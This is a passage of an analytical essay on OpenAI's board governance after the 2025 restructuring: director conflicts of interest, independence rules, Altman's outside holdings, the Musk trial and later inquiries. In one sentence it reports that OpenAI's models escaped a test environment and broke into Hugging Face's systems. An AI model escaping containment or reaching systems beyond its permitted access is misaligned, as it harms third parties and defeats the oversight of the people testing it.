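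Other commentators were milder. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, but thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called Lee's phrase "scorched-earth" extremely hyperbolic. Another researcher, Andrew Critch, thought OpenAI had overreached but gave it credit for going through the courts.

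Whatever the motive, the subpoena caused problems for Johnston. He found a lawyer and, at least up to October, avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for. But when he then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. He had not lost an existing policy, but a group that publishes accusations against large companies takes a serious risk without insurance.

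### Conflicts of interest among the critics

Ann O'Leary, one of the two lawyers who signed the May letter, defended OpenAI's scrutiny of its critics by raising conflicts of interest herself. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, she said the groups kept dodging the question of who funded them, and that the public should know whether their backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". Some of OpenAI's grounds for suspicion were weak. It suspected that one group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, was connected to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, but the homeowners were an elderly couple.

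O'Leary was right that a funder's financial interests can affect how much weight readers give to a critic, and the two watchdog groups had listed no donors next to their disclaimer. But her argument applies more strongly to OpenAI's directors because, unlike donors to an advocacy group, they vote on the company's future and owe a legal duty to the charity. D'Angelo, whose chatbot service competes with ChatGPT, comes close to the case she described.

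## What later evidence shows about the directors' independence

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it. The restructuring removed the profit caps and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. The foundation kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. Over the following year, a trial and several official inquiries revealed much more about the directors' outside interests than the two watchdog groups had known in June 2025.

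### Who counts as independent

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (MoU, 2025) sets out the conditions OpenAI accepted in return for the state's agreement not to object. It requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. These directors cannot be employees or managers and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". This is much wider than the equity test the groups had criticised, because it also applies to interests such as a stake in one of OpenAI's customers and relationships such as running that customer.

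But the PBC's own board decides which directors count as independent. The MoU sets no threshold above which a holding or business tie disqualifies a director, and the board doesn't have to publish its reasons. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, by contrast, a director of a listed company is not independent if he works for a firm whose yearly payments to or from the company exceed $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater. Whether Taylor and D'Angelo would pass such a test depends on what Sierra and Quora pay OpenAI, and those sums are not public.

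On the day the attorneys general announced their decision, Lovely wrote in Obsolete that four of the PBC's eight directors plausibly did not qualify as independent. His count is right. The nonprofit had nine directors, and all except Kolter also joined the PBC's board. Altman is not independent because he is an employee, and Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi had the business ties that the OpenAI Files described. That leaves Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Seligman and Summers, who are only half the board and not a majority. Lovely's only error was saying that the PBC had judged all four of the directors he questioned to be independent, since OpenAI did not class Altman that way.

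However, if any one of Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi counts as independent, the total rises to five and OpenAI meets the condition. Ogunlesi's tie is the weakest of the three, so someone who accepts the case against Taylor and D'Angelo but not the one against Ogunlesi should conclude that OpenAI complied.

By September 2026, OpenAI's directors looked less independent. Summers had left, and in July the company had added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Vélez founded and runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that both banks are OpenAI customers, important enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website. It counted six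 of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

All six also sat on the PBC's board, which had nine members, so OpenAI would need to clear two of the five outside directors among them to keep an independent majority. Vélez and Vince are probably the easiest to clear. A bank that buys AI tools can change supplier without much effect on its profits, whereas Sierra sells chatbots that run on OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this condition, but accepted that the company meets it if only employment counts.

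The MoU also requires the PBC to have three committees made up entirely of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that these committees exist. By the coalition's standard, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would have to fill all three committees.

### What the tax return covers

The OpenAI nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, lists eight of the nine directors as independent. It reports no business transactions with directors or companies they control.

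The question on the form is narrow, so this answer is weaker evidence against the groups' case than it appears. A company counts as controlled only if insiders own more than 35% of it, so a director could run an OpenAI customer and own a third of it without the question applying. The question also covers only the nonprofit's own transactions. The nonprofit had one employee and about $14 million in assets, while OpenAI's subsidiaries sold the models and bought the computing power. The return may therefore be accurate and still omit every deal that worried the groups.

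### Altman, Helion and Reddit

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 replaced some of the groups' guesses with figures. On 12 May, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). They included $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences.

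The groups had named all three, along with Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by the end of 2025. Their best guess of six companies also included Rewind AI and Rain AI, which were not among the nine on the court's list. It left out the chipmaker Cerebras and four smaller technology and drug companies that were on the list. The groups had therefore found the most valuable holdings. Their $1.6 billion estimate of Altman's total fortune was probably too low, since his Helion stake alone was worth more than that at a January 2025 valuation.

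Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement to secure future energy for OpenAI. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. If so, he followed the usual procedure for the agreement itself, but he had already recommended Helion to the people who would decide.

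The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman later asked OpenAI to lead an investment of about $500 million in Helion, and that he also sought OpenAI's involvement with Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office held a stake. The House Oversight Committee, citing the Journal, wrote that the investment would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. On paper, Altman's stake in Helion would have risen from $1.7 billion to about $11 billion. Some employees avoided the online channel set up to discuss the proposal because they worried that their comments might end up in court.

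OpenAI refused to invest in Helion. But it acquired rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used that agreement to attract other investors, according to *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), Shopifreaks' summary of the Journal's article. The refusal is good evidence that Altman could not simply get what he asked for. It is less clear whether the board or other executives stopped him, and the electricity deal may have raised the value of his stake anyway. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies explored a larger deal. He no longer owed Helion a director's duties, but he kept his financial interest in it.

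Altman used the word "recusal" loosely when he described his role in OpenAI's deal with Reddit. His Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public in 2024, and OpenAI signed a content partnership with it that May. Molo said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in spearheading the negotiations. Altman answered that the board was to approve any final terms, that he had other people in the room with him, and that this was "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Board approval is a safeguard, but recusal usually means staying out of the negotiations, and by his own account Altman took part in them.

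### Cerebras and the other shareholders

OpenAI agreed to buy computing power from Cerebras in December 2025, about two months after the MoU. The American Bazaar described a contract for up to 750 megawatts over three years, worth more than $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* suggests that the deal later grew, and also reports that OpenAI would receive equity in the chipmaker.

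Altman owned Cerebras shares, and so did Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. When Molo asked Brockman whether the contract had made his shares more valuable, Brockman conceded that it might have, according to The Verge's *We finished with the Microsoft investment pretty quickly*. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website from October 2026, reports that D'Angelo also owned shares. It attributes the holdings to evidence from the trial but does not give the size of D'Angelo's. The website is best read as advocacy, because its publishers had already written to Bonta in May to argue that the board lacked safeguards for independent oversight.

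The report card's charge of a pattern of self-dealing is hard to accept in the case of Altman and Cerebras, because his stake was small relative to his wealth. It was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025, less than a thousandth of the $4 billion fortune that Forbes attributed to him. The shares rose when Cerebras went public in May 2026, but OpenAI stood to gain too. Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* reported that OpenAI would eventually own 11% of Cerebras if it bought enough computing capacity. The published testimony does not establish whether Altman, Brockman or D'Angelo recused himself from the contract.

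The OpenAI Files could not have warned of the Cerebras contract, which was signed six months later. The groups' allegation against D'Angelo concerned Quora, and because Quora is an OpenAI customer, he would want OpenAI to charge less. His shares in Cerebras, a major supplier, create a different sort of conflict, because he would want OpenAI to spend more.

Brockman was not a director in 2025, so the groups' allegations about the board did not cover him. His finances still matter because if Altman stepped aside from a Helion or Cerebras deal and handed it to Brockman, his most senior colleague, there would still be a conflict of interest. At the trial, Brockman disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion, shares in two startups that Altman had backed, and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial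 ties to Altman* (2026). *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that he had also invested in Helion and in CoreWeave, another company with a major OpenAI partnership.

### Sierra, Quora and Global Infrastructure Partners

The later evidence adds less about the three outside directors the groups named. Sierra is now an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", according to the report card. This formal partnership is a closer tie than the one the groups described, and it gives Taylor a clearer reason to recuse himself, as he promised to do in 2024. It is not public whether he did so or who approved the partnership.

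Not For Private Gain described Quora's chatbot service as a major OpenAI customer and Ogunlesi's firm as a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. It mentioned no contract between that firm and OpenAI. The case against Ogunlesi therefore depends on the data-centre market as a whole, as it did in June 2025.

### The verdict

After the three-week trial, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and wanted the court to remove Altman as an officer and director.

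The reported outcome includes no finding on whether anyone handled the Helion, Reddit or Cerebras deals properly, although OpenAI won a case in which its opponent emphasized Altman's investments. His stakes in OpenAI's partners were largely undisputed by then. Altman had also confirmed an indirect interest in OpenAI itself through the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI usually replies that he holds no direct equity, which is consistent with that interest but incomplete.

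### The safety committee's record

The best evidence that the board did its job despite any conflicts of interest comes from Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can delay or halt the release of a model. At the trial, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that the committee's requests for information or data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

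Kolter gave this evidence under oath, and the groups had not accused him of a conflict of interest. The delays show that the committee used its power, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed or for how long, so they can't tell how much the delays hurt OpenAI.

Under the MoU, PBC directors dealing with safety and security must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", which would include a director's stake in a supplier. The rule does not cover ordinary commercial decisions, such as, normally, buying chips from Cerebras or electricity from Helion. Kolter's testimony is therefore encouraging about safety but has little to do with the alleged conflicts, most of which concern contracts and prices.

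Critics doubt that the committee has the resources to do even its own job. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to give away money. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the committee's role, but his answer suggests that the committee has little part in ensuring safety.

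A lack of money should not hold the nonprofit back. Its assets came to about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to more, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The PBC must also lend the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI had taken a week to realise that its models were responsible. The company said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, in a statement carried by Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. There is no public record of what the committee knew beforehand. The incident supports the complaint about thin resources better than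 the one about conflicts of interest, since nobody has shown that a director's outside business affected how OpenAI ran the tests.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

The nonprofit's other important power is to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that this power could become meaningless, because most of the people who would use it also sit on the PBC's board. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the PBC's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, so a director who put the mission first could lose their seat.

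Both attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in AI safety, to that role on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. According to the report card, the appointment met the requirement but not its intent, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

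California's MoU calls for one "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this means that someone already on the board in October 2025 had to give up a seat at the PBC, so Christiano, who was new, would not count. Delaware's requirement is easier to meet. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires only that two directors, including Kolter, not sit on the PBC's board.

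### Official inquiries

Several public bodies took up the subject in 2026. On 8 May, the House Oversight Committee gave Altman two weeks to provide a briefing and all documents since 2015 about OpenAI's audit committee and its conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers. These records are the most likely to show who recused themselves from which decisions. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its policy.

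Four days after the House letter, ten Republican attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, and asked for especially strict scrutiny of OpenAI's filings if it went public. They were mainly concerned about state pension funds, which would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares through pooled investments, as Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported. They based their request largely on press reports, and the SEC declined to comment. OpenAI's fullest answer to these accusations was Altman's testimony, in which he described his recusals and rejected Musk's claims.

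California may have more leverage. Catherine Bracy, a critic of the restructuring, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had confirmed in reply to a public records request that an investigation into OpenAI was ongoing. She did not say what it concerned. She also objected that no independent appraiser had verified that the nonprofit received fair value for what it gave up. In the MoU, Bonta relied on OpenAI's own assurance that the terms were fair, and his agreement not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. If directors' holdings were material and OpenAI had not disclosed them, he might have grounds to reopen the matter. What OpenAI told his office about those holdings is not public.

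The Internal Revenue Service has announced no action on the Midas Project's July 2025 complaint, but it keeps its examinations of taxpayers confidential, so it may still be examining the matter. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill concluded in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity. Public charities face looser rules on dealings with their directors than private foundations, which are almost entirely barred from doing business with them, even at a fair price.
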